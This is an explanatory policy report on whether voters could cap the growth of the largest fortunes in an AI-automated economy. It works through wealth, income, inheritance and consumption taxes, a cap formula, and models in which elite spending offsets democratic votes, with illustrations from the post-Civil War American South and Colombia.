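# Whether democratic majorities can tax, regulate or expropriate owners who reinvest for growth

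## The question, the actors and the instruments

A democratic majority can act through its legislature to tax private wealth, regulate firms and, within constitutional limits, take property from its owners. It is less clear how far that power reaches when a small group owns most of a country's productive assets. Artificial intelligence (AI) may make this question urgent. If machines come to do most of the work, most income will go to whoever owns them, and people who now live on wages could be left with little besides their votes. Could they use those votes to stop the largest owners from acquiring a growing share of all wealth?

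Suppose every AI system faithfully carries out the instructions of its *principal*, the person, firm, foundation or state that directs it. This rules out systems that pursue their own aims, the subject of much writing on AI risk, but principals can still be rivals. *AI labor*, the work of AI systems and robots, belongs to whoever owns or rents them, so a principal with more money commands more of it. One principal may have its machines run hospitals, while another has them build data centers whose earnings will pay for more data centers. The machines' obedience does not determine which principal will hold more in fifty years.

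David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave a pessimistic answer in a January 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He argued that even if AI systems serve particular people or groups, competition may steer civilisation toward "growth for growth's sake", which hardly anyone wants. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on a paper Duvenaud co-wrote, counters that obedient, unpaid machines pass all their income to human owners. Humans as a group would then lose nothing, but economic power would gather in a small fraction of them, leaving other voters in much the same position as in Duvenaud's scenario.

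The two main kinds of actor in this report are reinvestors and the human-centered majority. A *reinvestor* is a growth-maximizing principal that puts nearly all its returns into acquiring more capital. The *human-centered majority* consists of voters who want resources used for human welfare rather than further accumulation, and who outnumber reinvestors. At the same rate of return, reinvestors' wealth grows faster than that of owners who spend more. For example, at 10 percent a year, an owner who reinvests everything multiplies a fortune about 117 times in fifty years, while an owner who spends half of each year's return multiplies it about 11 times.

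Both are ideal types, and most real owners are mixed. A university endowment accumulates capital and also pays for teaching. A founder may hold shares for decades and then give them away, and a worker who saves for retirement behaves like a reinvestor until the pension starts. Voters are mixed too, since many own a house or shares and gain when returns rise. The pure reinvestor is useful as the hard case for a cap on accumulation.

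### Why accumulation used to correct itself

National income consists of pay for work (the *labor share*) and income from owning capital (the *capital share*). Capital here means everything productive other than labor, from a barber's chair to a chip factory. The capital share is rK/Y, where K is the stock of capital, r is the yearly return on each unit and Y is national income. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the capital share's historical range in developed countries at 20 to 40 percent. Most income has therefore been paid as wages, even where a few families owned most of the capital.

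When the rich save more, the capital stock (K) rises and the rate of return (r) falls. Their total income from capital, rK, depends on which effect is larger. Suppose a capital stock of 100 earns 6 percent, so its owners receive 6. They double the stock to 200, but there are too few workers to use it all, so the return drops to 2.5 percent and the owners together receive 5. Each worker has more equipment, produces more and can get a higher wage. A single owner may still gain by saving, but when all of them save, they lower one another's returns.

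Economists measure the strength of this effect by the *elasticity of substitution* between capital and labor. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is 2. Accumulation increases the capital share if the elasticity is above 1 and reduces it if the elasticity is below 1. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow until a war or strong redistribution interrupts it. His argument requires an elasticity above 1. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States.

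This correction acts on incomes but does much less to change who owns the capital. The mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that patient households would eventually own a society's entire capital stock. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved it for a model economy with a fixed set of households that cannot borrow, where the single most patient household owns everything after some finite time. The proof depends on that set being fixed. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, let new households keep arriving with no wealth and found that less patient households can keep some capital. Even in Ramsey's version, households without capital still have wages to live on.

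### What full automation would change

*Full automation* is a state of the economy in which human labor is no longer needed to produce what people value. People might still work, and Trammell and Patel allow that their wages could be very high, but a shortage of workers would no longer limit production. Because additional robots can produce without additional workers, returns to capital don't fall much as the stock of robots grows, and capital's share of income rises toward 100 percent. Income inequality then comes to match inequality in the ownership of capital.

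Ownership is far more unequal than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Listed shares are even more concentrated. In 2023 the wealthiest 1 percent of American households held 54 percent of them, the next 9 percent held 39 percent, and the bottom half held 1 percent. Much of what poorer households own is housing, which is not used to make computers or robots.

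Trammell and Patel first imagine a fully automated economy in which everyone faces the same tax rate, saves the same fraction, earns the same return and suffers no shocks. Income inequality would settle at some high level, perhaps a Gini of 0.95; the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They expect saving rates and returns to differ, however, because the rich save more and can buy into fast-growing private firms that small investors cannot reach. Inequality would then keep rising, and nearly everything would pass to those who start out richest and save the most. Taking the right amount of risk also helps, which they describe with the Kelly rule, a formula for balancing rapid growth against the chance of ruin by maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. Owners can also bind their heirs to the same plan, through a trust or through AI systems with fixed instructions,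 and an owner who does all this is close to the reinvestor this report considers.

The English aristocracy does not fit the "start out richest" part well. It owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth, as Duvenaud remarks in the highlights that Rob Wiblin published from their interview. Trammell and Patel argue that new fortunes have come from founders and early employees, who had labor to sell, and that this source of turnover ends when the entrepreneurs are themselves machines with owners. Their argument covers the period after the transition. During the transition, newcomers could still displace old money, so the fortunes that matter are those in place when full automation arrives.

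### Whether some human work stays a bottleneck

The main doubt about this thesis is that human work may stay scarce. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, model what happens if it does and if it doesn't. If some essential tasks still need people, workers move into those tasks and earn well because their labor is scarce relative to everything else. The capital share levels off below 100 percent, and inequality, after a possibly long rise, falls back toward its pre-AI level. If machines can do every essential task, the capital share goes to 100 percent. In their model, that income goes to owners of computing hardware and robots, because software is easy to copy and hardware becomes the scarce input.

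Which possibility applies depends partly on buyers' tastes. Some people will always pay to hear a human singer. Trammell and Patel answer that full automation only requires buyers to regard a machine-made alternative as a fairly close substitute, so that spending does not shift heavily toward human work as machine-made goods become plentiful. Nobody yet knows whether buyers will behave that way.

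The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) makes a more technical objection in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*. The capital share can rise without reaching 100 percent. For capital to outgrow labor forever, the next machine must always earn more than its yearly loss of value plus the return savers demand for waiting. Advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 percent of its value a year, mostly because better models replace it. If savers demand another 3 percent, each new machine must earn more than 33 percent a year, however large the capital stock grows. If returns ever fall below that, accumulation stops, and the capital share might settle at 60, 70 or 80 percent.

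Reinvestors are more patient than Albrecht's savers, but their patience lowers only the small part of the hurdle. His objection is therefore strong against the endpoint but weaker against the political problem. If 75 percent of income went to capital, and capital were distributed as American shares are today, the top tenth of households would receive about 70 percent of national income from capital alone.

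Albrecht also warns that a tax on capital can hurt the people it is meant to help while they still earn wages. Savers who insist on a given after-tax return will invest less when the tax rises, and workers with less equipment earn less. The loss is larger when capital and labor are easier to substitute for each other. A majority that imposes a cap early might therefore lower its own wages, and this loss would fade only as wages stopped mattering.

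### The instruments

A *wealth tax* is a recurring tax on the value of what a person owns, minus debts. A *capital levy* is a one-time tax on wealth. Legislatures can also tax the income from capital, or tax estates at death. Trammell and Patel favor heavy taxes on large inheritances. They argue that people care less about their heirs' money than about their own future spending, and so would cut their saving less in response.

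Other instruments act on firms. Antitrust law lets a state block mergers, forbid conduct that shuts out rivals, or break up a company. A breakup reduces the company's power in its market, but the shareholders receive shares in the pieces and may be no poorer. A state can go further and limit the size of corporations. A *special charter* is a legislative act that creates one corporation and sets its purpose, its powers and often its size and lifespan. *General incorporation*, the system familiar today, lets anyone who meets standard conditions form a corporation without such an act.

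*Expropriation* is the compulsory taking of assets by the state, with full, partial or no compensation. Compensation matters because an owner who is paid full value has different assets afterwards but the same wealth. Public ownership puts capital in the hands of the state or a public fund. A related proposal, universal basic capital, would give each person a claim on part of the country's capital and its income. Growiec and colleagues stress that people must not be able to sell these claims, or ownership would concentrate again. Trammell and Patel add a minimum spending rule that would require wealthy individuals to spend a set fraction of their assets, as American foundations already must.

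### Revenue, incomes and shares

These instruments can serve three aims: raising revenue for the state, guaranteeing people an income, and stopping the largest holders' share of capital from growing. Here, "cap" refers only to the last.

| Policy | Revenue | People's incomes | Largest holders' share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat consumption tax with equal payouts | Yes, in proportion to spending | Gaps narrow somewhat | Keeps growing |
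| Capital tax with equal payouts | Yes | Gaps narrow | Stops growing only if the rate is high enough |
| Tax on land and natural resources | Yes, within a low ceiling | Some support | Little effect |
| Universal basic capital | Not its purpose | Rise with the capital stock | Falls, if people cannot sell their claims |
| Minimum spending rule | Little or none | No direct support | Stops growing, if owners really spend |

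A consumption tax shows the difference most clearly, because a reinvestor who spends 1 percent of its returns pays tax only on that 1 percent. Trammell and Patel say that a flat consumption tax with equal payouts does not discourage saving, but that capital still ends up completely concentrated where large investors earn higher returns. Taxes on natural resources are limited in another way, because those resources earn only about 5 percent of global income. The spending rule, by contrast, might raise no revenue and still hold back the largest fortunes, provided owners cannot pass off investment, such as research, as spending.

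Growiec and colleagues find that a capital tax that pays for a basic income narrows income gaps but doesn't change who owns what. Even a tax that took nearly all the returns and shared them equally would leave the assets with the same few owners. This finding depends partly on their assumption that every holding grows in proportion unless policy intervenes. If the holdings of owners who reinvest grow faster than everyone else's, a tax can slow that growth by an amount that depends on the rate.

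Shares matter even if everyone has a good income, because that income depends on a law that the owners have reasons to weaken. Growiec and colleagues expect them to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than the returns on capital. Even if no one repealed the law, a fixed payment in an economy that grows 20 percent a year would lose more than four-fifths of its value relative to average income within ten years.

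### Three tests for a cap

Even a large enough cap works only if the majority enacts it, it reaches the assets, and the state can enforce it against resistance.

Majority support does not guarantee that a measure is enacted, because wealthy owners can pay for campaigns and lobbyists. A country may become a *captured democracy*, one that keeps its elections but adopts the economic rules its elite prefers. Trammell and Patel see two forces that favor enactment. Once machines do the work, the state no longer needs to let people keep large rewards for effort, and voters tend to regard income from inherited capital as less deserved than pay.

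Officials must find and value assets before they can tax or expropriate them. A private AI company's value lies largely in technology that outsiders cannot easily appraise. Owners can also respond with *capital flight*, moving themselves, their reported wealth or their new investment out of a jurisdiction to escape its taxes or rules. Governments may lower their taxes to attract or keep these owners, which is called *tax competition*.

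Enforcement depends on the relation between *de jure power*, which the law assigns through votes and offices, and *de facto power*, which comes from money, organization or force. People have so far staffed tax offices, courts and police, and most of them have had more in common with the majority than with the largest owners. Machines that obey whoever controls them could do the same jobs, and enforcement would then depend heavily on who that is.

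The American rule on foundations shows that a law can be enacted and still have little effect. Foundations have long been required to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year. According to Trammell and Patel, they can avoid much of this requirement in various ways, and if returns in an automated economy are many times higher than 5 percent, even a foundation that complied fully would grow almost as fast as one under no such rule.

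## How high a tax must be to stop the largest fortunes from outgrowing the rest

Like the spending rule for foundations, a wealth tax that restrains an owner who earns 5 percent a year hardly slows one who earns 100 percent. A legislature that wants to stop a fortune from outgrowing the rest therefore has to base the tax rate on both how fast that fortune is growing and how fast total wealth is growing.

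### The cap formula

Let F be a reinvestor's fortune and W total wealth, so that the reinvestor's share is F/W. Before tax, the fortune grows at a rate g, which is the owner's return minus whatever the owner spends. Total wealth grows at a rate G. A yearly wealth tax at a rate τ lowers the fortune's growth to g − τ, so the share grows at g − τ − G. It stays constant when

τ = g − G.

A higher tax rate shrinks the share, while a lower one only slows its rise. The subtraction is exact if growth and tax accrue continuously instead of once a year.

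If a reinvestor's fortune grows at 7.5 percent a year in a slow economy and total wealth grows at 4 percent, the cap, or the tax rate that keeps the fortune's share of wealth from growing, is 3.5 percent. Without a tax the share doubles in about 20 years, and with a 2 percent tax in about 46. In a fast, automated economy the fortune might grow at 100 percent and total wealth at 90 percent, so the cap would be 10 percent. A 2 percent tax would leave a gap of 8 points, and the share would double in about nine years instead of seven. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows what returns full automation would bring.

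The rate in the formula is an average over the whole fortune, and it can be well below the top rate in the law. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed in 2019 to tax American wealth at 2 percent above $50 million and 3 percent above $1 billion. Saez and Zucman (2019) calculate in *Progressive Wealth Taxation* that a family with $2 billion would owe $49 million, or 2.45 percent. Hidden assets lower the average further. If an owner conceals a quarter of a fortune, an average rate of 3.5 percent on the whole fortune requires a rate of about 4.7 percent on the rest.

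At very high growth rates, the valuation date also matters. Suppose the government in the fast economy collects the tax once a year. The cap is 9.5 percent if it values the fortune at the end of the year, but 26 percent if it uses the value from the start, because the fortune grows to 2.7 times its size during the year.

The formula takes the growth of total wealth as given, but redistribution can change it. Suppose the reinvestor in the slow economy owns 20 percent of all wealth. If the government gives the revenue to people who save all of it, total wealth keeps growing at 4 percent and a 3.5 percent tax is enough. If the recipients spend it all, total wealth grows more slowly and the reinvestor's share still rises under that tax. The tax then has to be about 4.4 percent, which is the gap between the reinvestor's growth and everyone else's. In the fast economy, spending the revenue raises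 the required tax from 10 to 12.5 percent, or to 20 percent if the reinvestor owns half of all wealth.

The timing of the tax matters for a similar reason. Once a reinvestor owns nearly all wealth, total wealth grows nearly as fast as the reinvestor's fortune, so the formula gives a rate close to zero. That rate would hold the reinvestor's share constant but leave almost nothing for anyone else.

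### What a wealth tax since 1982 would have done

Saez and Zucman applied this kind of arithmetic to the 400 richest Americans, whose fortunes *Forbes* magazine has estimated since 1982. The group's share of American wealth rose from slightly under 1 percent in 1982 to about 3.5 percent in 2018. The share therefore grew by roughly 3.5 percent a year, about the same as the gap in the slow economy above.

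They then recalculated each fortune as if a wealth tax had applied in every year, and picked out the richest families again under the new figures. They assumed that nobody evaded the tax and that fortunes otherwise grew as they really had. With Warren's rates, the top 400 would have owned about 2 percent of wealth in 2018. A 10 percent rate above $1 billion would have kept them at about 1 percent, close to where they started, and a 90 percent rate would have cut them to about 0.4 percent. (The $1 billion threshold applies to 2018 and is lower in earlier years, in line with average family wealth.)

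With Warren's top rate of 3 percent, the share would have been 2 percent. The formula might suggest about 1.2 percent, because the rate is only half a point below the 3.5 percent gap. The difference comes mainly from turnover. The billionaires of 2018 had been on the list for 15 years on average, so many had escaped the tax for most of the period. After 15 years at 3 percent, a fortune is 63 percent of what it would have been without the tax, and after 36 years it is 33 percent. Even at the 10 percent rate, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg would still have had tens of billions of dollars, while older fortunes such as Warren Buffett's would have shrunk much more.

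A reinvestor that stays on the list forever pays every year, so the tax removes far more of its fortune, but that fortune may still grow faster than everyone else's. In the fast economy, 36 years of a 2 percent tax would leave a reinvestor with about half the fortune it would have had without the tax, yet its share would still double every nine years for as long as the gap in growth rates lasted.

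The *Forbes* exercise also shows that capping fortunes and raising revenue require different tax rates. The 90 percent tax holds down the largest fortunes best but would raise almost nothing after its first year. Saez and Zucman find that the wealth tax rate on billionaires that raises the most money in the long run is 1/(1 + e), where e is the average number of years they have paid the tax. With an average of 15 years, this rate is 6.25 percent. If fortunes lasted long enough for the average to reach 50 years, it would be only about 2 percent. A finance ministry that cared only about revenue could therefore choose a rate far too low to cap anyone in the fast economy.

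### Converting between wealth and income taxes

A wealth tax at rate τ on an asset with return r takes the same amount as an income tax at rate τ/r. A 2 percent wealth tax takes 40 percent of a 5 percent return, but only 2 percent of a 100 percent return. If automation raised returns that much, a severe wealth tax would become trivial without any change in the law, while a 40 percent tax on capital income would still take 40 percent of the return.

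For a reinvestor that spends nothing, the 3.5 percent cap in the slow economy is equivalent to an income tax of about 47 percent, and the 10 percent cap in the fast economy is equivalent to one of only 10 percent. So the fast economy needs a higher wealth tax, but that tax takes a smaller share of the owner's return.

An income tax can cap the growth of the largest fortunes only if it covers gains on assets the owner has not sold. Most countries tax such gains at sale, and an owner who reinvests may never sell. Saez and Zucman note that very wealthy families can report far less income than their assets earn. They estimate that the 400 richest Americans paid 23 percent of their income in taxes of all kinds in 2018, less than the 28 percent that Americans paid on average.

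### Which taxes reach an owner who hardly consumes

The table gives the rate at which each tax or rule would hold a reinvestor's share of total wealth constant. The rates are calculated for a reinvestor who spends nothing voluntarily, with the growth of total wealth taken as given.

| Tax or rule | Slow economy (7.5% against 4%) | Fast economy (100% against 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth, every year | 3.5% | 10% |
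| Capital income, including unsold gains | 47% | 10% |
| Inheritance, once every 30 years | 65% | 95% |
| Consumption | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |
| Land and natural resources, at about 5% of income | Even 100% is too little | Even 100% is too little |
| Minimum spending, as a share of assets | 3.5% | 10% |

Economists often prefer to tax consumption because a constant rate gives people no reason to spend sooner rather than later. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, prove that such a tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time levy on existing wealth. For example, a permanent 25 percent tax on purchases reduces what any fortune can buy by 20 percent. In their model of an economy without labor, a government that kept raising this tax and paid out the proceeds equally could nearly equalize consumption without discouraging saving. This is a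 strong argument for taxing consumption if the majority cares only about living standards.

A progressive consumption tax does nothing about ownership. Saez and Zucman point out that Bezos may not consume his fortune for decades, and that his heirs could postpone payment further. Trammell and Patel think that such a tax would be roughly equivalent to a tax on capital income, because people eventually consume every dollar they invest. They add that the rich might delay consumption until tax rates are lower. But an owner who reinvests and never plans to consume can put off the tax forever. Trammell and Patel conclude that if concentrated wealth is itself the problem, the expected future tax bill must be a larger fraction of a large fortune than of a small one.

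The same distinction applies to proposals for taxing AI. Korinek and Lockwood recommend that a tax on tokens, the units in which companies meter AI output, should exempt business use. The exemption makes it a consumption tax, so an owner who reinvests by having AI systems design new data centers would pay nothing. Taxes on computing hardware or robots are taxes on capital, so that owner would have to pay them.

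An inheritance tax falls due too rarely to keep a fortune's share of wealth steadily capped. At the gap assumed for the fast economy, a reinvestor that began with 1 percent of all wealth would own about 20 percent after 30 years, when the tax was first due. The rate has to rise if owners live longer, and if a trust or company holds the fortune, there may be no death to trigger the tax. Existing estate taxes fall far short of what a cap would require even in the slow economy. The American estate tax had a 40 percent rate in 2017, but according to Saez and Zucman it raised only about 0.13 percent of the wealth of the richest 0.1 percent of households, down from 0.7 percent in 1976.

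Taxing land and natural resources does not reduce their supply, but they earn only about 5 percent of income. Trammell and Patel explain that a government cannot take more than all of that, because nobody would want to own land on which the tax exceeded the rent. City land adds to the total today because people pay to live near one another. Korinek and Lockwood would extend the tax to radio spectrum, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can reproduce, and would also tax monopoly profits heavily. If a reinvestor outgrows other owners only because of a monopoly, the tax on monopoly profits could remove its advantage, but officials would have to separate those profits from the reward for risk or earlier research.

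The cap formula applies directly to a spending rule, because a fortune grows 3.5 percentage points more slowly if its owner has to spend 3.5 percent of it each year. The 5 percent that American law requires of foundations would be more than enough in the slow economy but only half of what would be needed in the fast one. Trammell and Patel observe that if the state confiscates whatever an owner fails to spend, the rule amounts to a 100 percent tax on saving above a certain level.

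### How much to harvest from AI capital

Korinek and Lockwood also ask which tax would be best for people once AI capital dominates the economy. They compare this capital to a growing tree from which people take a harvest each year. In their model, a single AI entity owns all capital and spends some of its output on goals that don't benefit people. The entity could be an autonomous system, or it could represent a few human owners who already consume as much as they want. The second case is close to a reinvestor with obedient machines.

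Each year the entity's capital, K, becomes AK, which includes both new output and what is left of the old capital. The entity spends a fixed fraction on its own goals and keeps γAK, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures its patience. The government takes a fraction τ of what the entity keeps, so people consume τγAK in revenue this year, and (1 − τ)γAK remains as next year's capital. A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital for next year.

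The model measures people's welfare by adding up the logarithm of consumption in every year. It multiplies each successive year by another factor β, usually about 0.96, because people value next year's consumption about 4 percent less than this year's. The tax affects this sum in two ways. It adds ln τ in every year, and it adds ln(1 − τ) once for each year that the capital has already paid. Over all years, with the weights, these come to

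ln τ/(1 − β) + β ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)².

The total is greatest when τ = 1 − β, or about 4 percent. This rate equals the human discount rate, the rate at which people mark down the future, and does not depend on how productive the machines are.

The tax is in effect a wealth tax, because it falls on the capital itself as well as on the new output. If untaxed capital would grow 20 percent a year, the 4 percent tax takes about a quarter of that growth. Capital and human consumption then both grow by about 15 percent a year.

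The 4 percent figure depends on the assumption of logarithmic utility. Korinek and Lockwood also consider people who are less willing to trade consumption now for consumption later. They want more of a growing harvest early, and at 20 percent growth the best tax for them is about 11 percent. If capital doubled every year, the same formula would give about 31 percent.

None of these rates comes from a calculation about shares of capital. The entity is assumed to own all capital, and it still does a century later because people consume all the revenue. In the examples above, a 4 percent tax would be slightly more than needed to cap a small fortune's share in the slow economy. In the fast economy it would leave a gap of 6 points, and the reinvestor's share would double in under twelve years. More patient voters would choose a lower tax, although the rate needed to cap the share would not fall.

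### The cost to growth and wages

A tax on capital discourages saving, and Trammell and Patel expect this to do more damage after full automation. Today, less saving leaves a country with less capital but has little effect on its long-run growth, which depends on technology that makes workers more productive. In an economy where machines build more machines, less saving reduces the long-run growth rate. If a reinvestor in the fast economy again owns 20 percent of wealth and pays 12.5 percent of its wealth a year to people who spend it, total wealth grows at 87.5 percent a year instead of 90. After ten years, total wealth is 22 percent smaller than it would have been, though it has still grown several thousandfold.

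Trammell and Patel would accept this cost to keep ownership, and the power it brings, widely spread. By contrast, Korinek and Lockwood prove that, in their model of an economy with human consumers, a government can replace any tax on capital income with a consumption tax, suitable wage taxes and payouts, making some people better off and nobody worse off. But people in that model care only about their own consumption and work, not about who controls the capital. The result also assumes that the government can raise the consumption tax as high as needed. When evasion or administrative costs prevent this, Korinek and Lockwood find that some tax on capital income is worthwhile.

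If a capital tax lowers wages, as Albrecht warns, owners may not bear it at all. Suppose savers insist on 5 percent after tax and the government takes 40 percent of their return. They will invest only where they can earn at least 8.3 percent before tax, so the capital stock shrinks until machines are scarce enough to earn that much. Owners still get 5 percent, and workers bear the cost through lower wages. Albrecht adds that a worldwide agreement would stop owners from moving their capital but could not make them save. He sees a contradiction in arguing both that capital can multiply almost without limit and that its owners cannot avoid a tax on it.

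The size of this effect depends on how strongly savers respond to a lower return. One of the two best-known arguments for a zero tax on capital assumes the extreme case, in which savers accept no lower return in the long run. Saez and Zucman reply that the evidence does not support this assumption. If savers respond less strongly, the best tax is above zero.

Reinvestors also differ from the savers in Albrecht's example because they keep investing by definition, whereas a saver who dislikes the after-tax return can spend the money instead. The entity in Korinek and Lockwood's harvesting model likewise spends the same fraction of its output at every tax rate, although they get this result by assuming that its goals also follow a logarithm. A cap with a high threshold could therefore apply to reinvestors but not to ordinary savers.

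Even so, money that the government takes from a reinvestor and pays out for consumption no longer buys machines. Saez and Zucman reply that foreign investors may replace the lost American saving, and that a tax on wealth above $50 million would apply to only about 10 percent of household wealth. But foreigners cannot replace that saving if every country imposes the same tax, and after decades of reinvestment the largest fortunes would account for much more than 10 percent of household wealth.

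Their other suggestion, that the rest of the population or the government could save more, holds up better. Saez and Zucman cite evidence that automatic enrollment in pension plans raises saving far more than tax breaks do. The government could also invest the tax revenue in a public fund or in capital accounts for citizens, so that the machines still get built, but under different ownership.

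## How wealth can outweigh votes in making tax law

These taxes can limit a fortune only if a legislature adopts them. The simplest economic theory of voting predicts that a legislature will, because most people earn less than the average and gain when the government taxes everyone at the same rate and divides the revenue equally. In *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, Meltzer and Richard (1981) worked out what tax rate such a majority would choose.

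Suppose average earnings are $60,000 without a tax and fall by $300 for every percentage point of tax, because people work less. A voter who earns a steady $40,000 does best at a rate of 33 percent, where she pays about $13,300 and receives about $16,700 as her equal share of the revenue. If she earned $30,000, she would prefer 50 percent. The lower a voter's income, the higher the rate she prefers, so the voter with the median income decides. A few very high earners pull the average above the median, and the wider that gap, the more redistribution the majority should choose.

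After full automation, most voters might earn nothing. In Meltzer and Richard's model, a decisive voter who earns nothing picks the tax rate that raises the most revenue. But that rate can be too low to cap the largest fortunes, as Saez and Zucman's figures showed.

### How well the prediction has held

The evidence for the theory is weak. The United States has more unequal incomes than the Scandinavian countries but a smaller government. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017), in *Inequality and the Size of Government*, list several earlier studies that found either no significant link between inequality and government size or a negative one. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government* adapted the theory to the American states and found little support for it in data from 1979 to 1991.

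Luo and colleagues think Meltzer and Richard's model goes wrong because it leaves out capital, so the only rich people in it are highly productive workers. Luo and colleagues add income from capital and assume that the government cannot tax it. When the richest people receive more of this income, they work less and pay less tax. A tax on earnings then brings the median voter less, so she prefers a lower rate.

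They tested this on 15 developed countries from 1960 to 2007, using the top 1 percent's share of income as a stand-in for inequality in capital income. When that share was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference in the data), government spending was lower by about 2.6 percent of national income. Once they allowed for inequality in capital income, more unequal wages went with larger government, as Meltzer and Richard had predicted. *Inequality and the size of US state government* (2021) reports the same negative association between capital income and government size among American states.

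The top 1 percent's income is an imperfect stand-in because it includes large salaries. The explanation also assumes what a majority determined to impose a cap would try to change. Luo and colleagues call it an open question why the median voter tolerates untaxed capital, and suggest that she may fear capital flight or other economic losses.

Voters may also want less redistribution than the theory expects. OECD's *Learning about inequality and demand for redistribution* pooled survey experiments in which researchers told randomly chosen respondents how unequal incomes were or where they stood in the income distribution. The information changed respondents' perceptions and concerns considerably but had only a small effect on how much redistribution they wanted. Distrust of government does not explain this well, since IPSP's *Value in equality* (2025), a brief from an international panel of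 social scientists, reports that restoring trust does not raise demand for redistribution. These findings cast doubt on whether a human-centered majority exists today, and even if one did, it would still have to overcome owners' opposition to pass its law.

### A contest between money and votes

Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, model a yearly contest between a small elite and a large body of citizens. The elite's power is its total spending multiplied by φ, which measures how much power each dollar buys. The money can go to lobbying, bribes, the takeover of a political party or armed force. The citizens' power is a random number, ω, which is high in years when they happen to organize well. In a democracy they also receive a fixed bonus, η, for their votes. The elite therefore wins in a democracy if

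φ × (total spending) ≥ ω + η,

and without democracy it needs only to match ω. The winner sets the economic rules for that year and decides whether the next year starts as a democracy. The elite has to choose its spending before it knows ω.

Citizens could spend money too, but in the model they don't, because each has so little to gain. Suppose a new tax would cost each of ten owners $115 million a year and give each of ten million citizens $115. If $1 million of spending changes the tax's chance of passing by about 0.9 percentage points, an owner who spends $1 million can expect to save about $1 million, while a citizen who spends $100 can expect to gain about a hundredth of a cent.

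The same ten owners can illustrate the main result. Suppose power is measured in millions of dollars, so that φ is 1, and the owners care only about the current year. Suppose also that ω never falls below −30 and exceeds −10 half the time, 10 a quarter of the time, 30 an eighth of the time, and so on. Without democracy, the owners spend $10 million in total and win whenever ω is 10 or less, which is 75 percent of the time. They stop there because the next million would raise their chance of winning by slightly less than 0.9 percentage points, too little to be worth the money to the owner who pays.

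If the citizens now gain the vote, with a bonus of 20, owners who still spent $10 million would win only half the time. But another million would now add about 1.7 percentage points to their chance of winning, which is worth almost $2 million to the owner who pays it. So they keep spending until the total reaches $30 million and their chance of winning is back at 75 percent. Each owner pays $3 million instead of $1 million, and the tax is no more likely to pass than before the citizens could vote.

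In general, if M is the number of owners and θ is what each of them spends, then

θ(democracy) = θ(nondemocracy) + η/(φM).

The extra spending buys exactly η units of power, which cancels the bonus. Acemoglu and Robinson call this *invariance*. Citizens still win in some years, but equally often under both systems.

### What breaks the result

Exact invariance depends on special assumptions, and the most useful one to change is that money buys as much power in a democracy as elsewhere. If strict limits on campaign spending or honest officials halved the power each dollar buys in the example, the owners would spend $20 million and win half the time instead of three-quarters. The offset is also incomplete if each additional unit of power costs more than the last.

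Acemoglu and Robinson show that, over some range, making votes stronger makes the elite more likely to win. Owners who look ahead see that a larger bonus would make future democracy more expensive for them, so they spend more now to avoid it. A very large bonus can reverse the effect. With a bonus of 100 in the example, a single owner would have to spend $110 million for a 75 percent chance of saving $115 million, and would not try. Ten owners would each still spend $11 million if they expected the others to do the same. Whether democracy becomes secure can therefore depend on what the owners expect of one another.

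In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a "captured democracy" can arise when abolishing elections is harder than controlling economic policy. A narrow win over the citizens lets the elite write the economic rules, but it needs a clear win to end democracy. In a democracy, the elite spends heavily in the hope of a clear win, and so it gets many narrow ones. It therefore gets its preferred economic rules more often with elections than without them. Citizens still defend democracy because it brings them other benefits, such as public services they value. The finding that the elite gets its way more often under democracy depends on an assumption about how the citizens' strength varies. Under other assumptions, the elite may win no more often than it would without elections, though it still wins some of the time.

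### The American South after the Civil War

The theory grew partly out of a historical puzzle, which Acemoglu and Robinson describe in a 2006 working-paper version of their article. The Civil War ended slavery in the American South, and freed men gained the vote. Yet the region kept its large plantations and its poor, uneducated workforce. Income per person fell from about 70 percent of the national average before the war to about half afterwards, and it stayed near that level until the 1940s.

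The planters had lost their slaves, but they kept their land after President Andrew Johnson vetoed a plan to give freed people 40-acre plots. In five Alabama counties, 18 of the 25 largest landholders in 1870 came from families in the 1860 planter elite. Alabama's legislature passed a vagrancy law and a law against luring workers away from their employers, and the Ku Klux Klan used terror to keep Black workers in the cotton fields. After federal troops left in 1877, Southern governments used poll taxes and literacy tests to take the vote from Black citizens and many poor whites.

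This order broke down only after the Second World War. Black workers left for the North in large numbers, and by the end of the 1950s machines picked half the crop in the main cotton states. The civil rights movement and the federal laws of 1964 and 1965 then made it much harder for landowners to control elections.

The Southern case supports the general idea that an elite can recover by other means what it loses in law. It is weaker evidence that money can outweigh votes, because the planters relied on violence and eventually took away the right to vote. Mechanization also weakened the planters' motive, since cotton-picking machines reduced their need for cheap labor. In an automated economy, owners would have more reason to fight a cap on accumulation as automation advanced, because the cap would take their machines' earnings.

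Colombia is closer to a captured democracy because it mostly kept holding elections. The same two parties dominated from 1850, and in 1958 they agreed to split the legislature equally and take turns in the presidency. When a new party, the Unión Patriótica, won seats in 1986, assassins killed more than 500 of its members and destroyed it within about two years.

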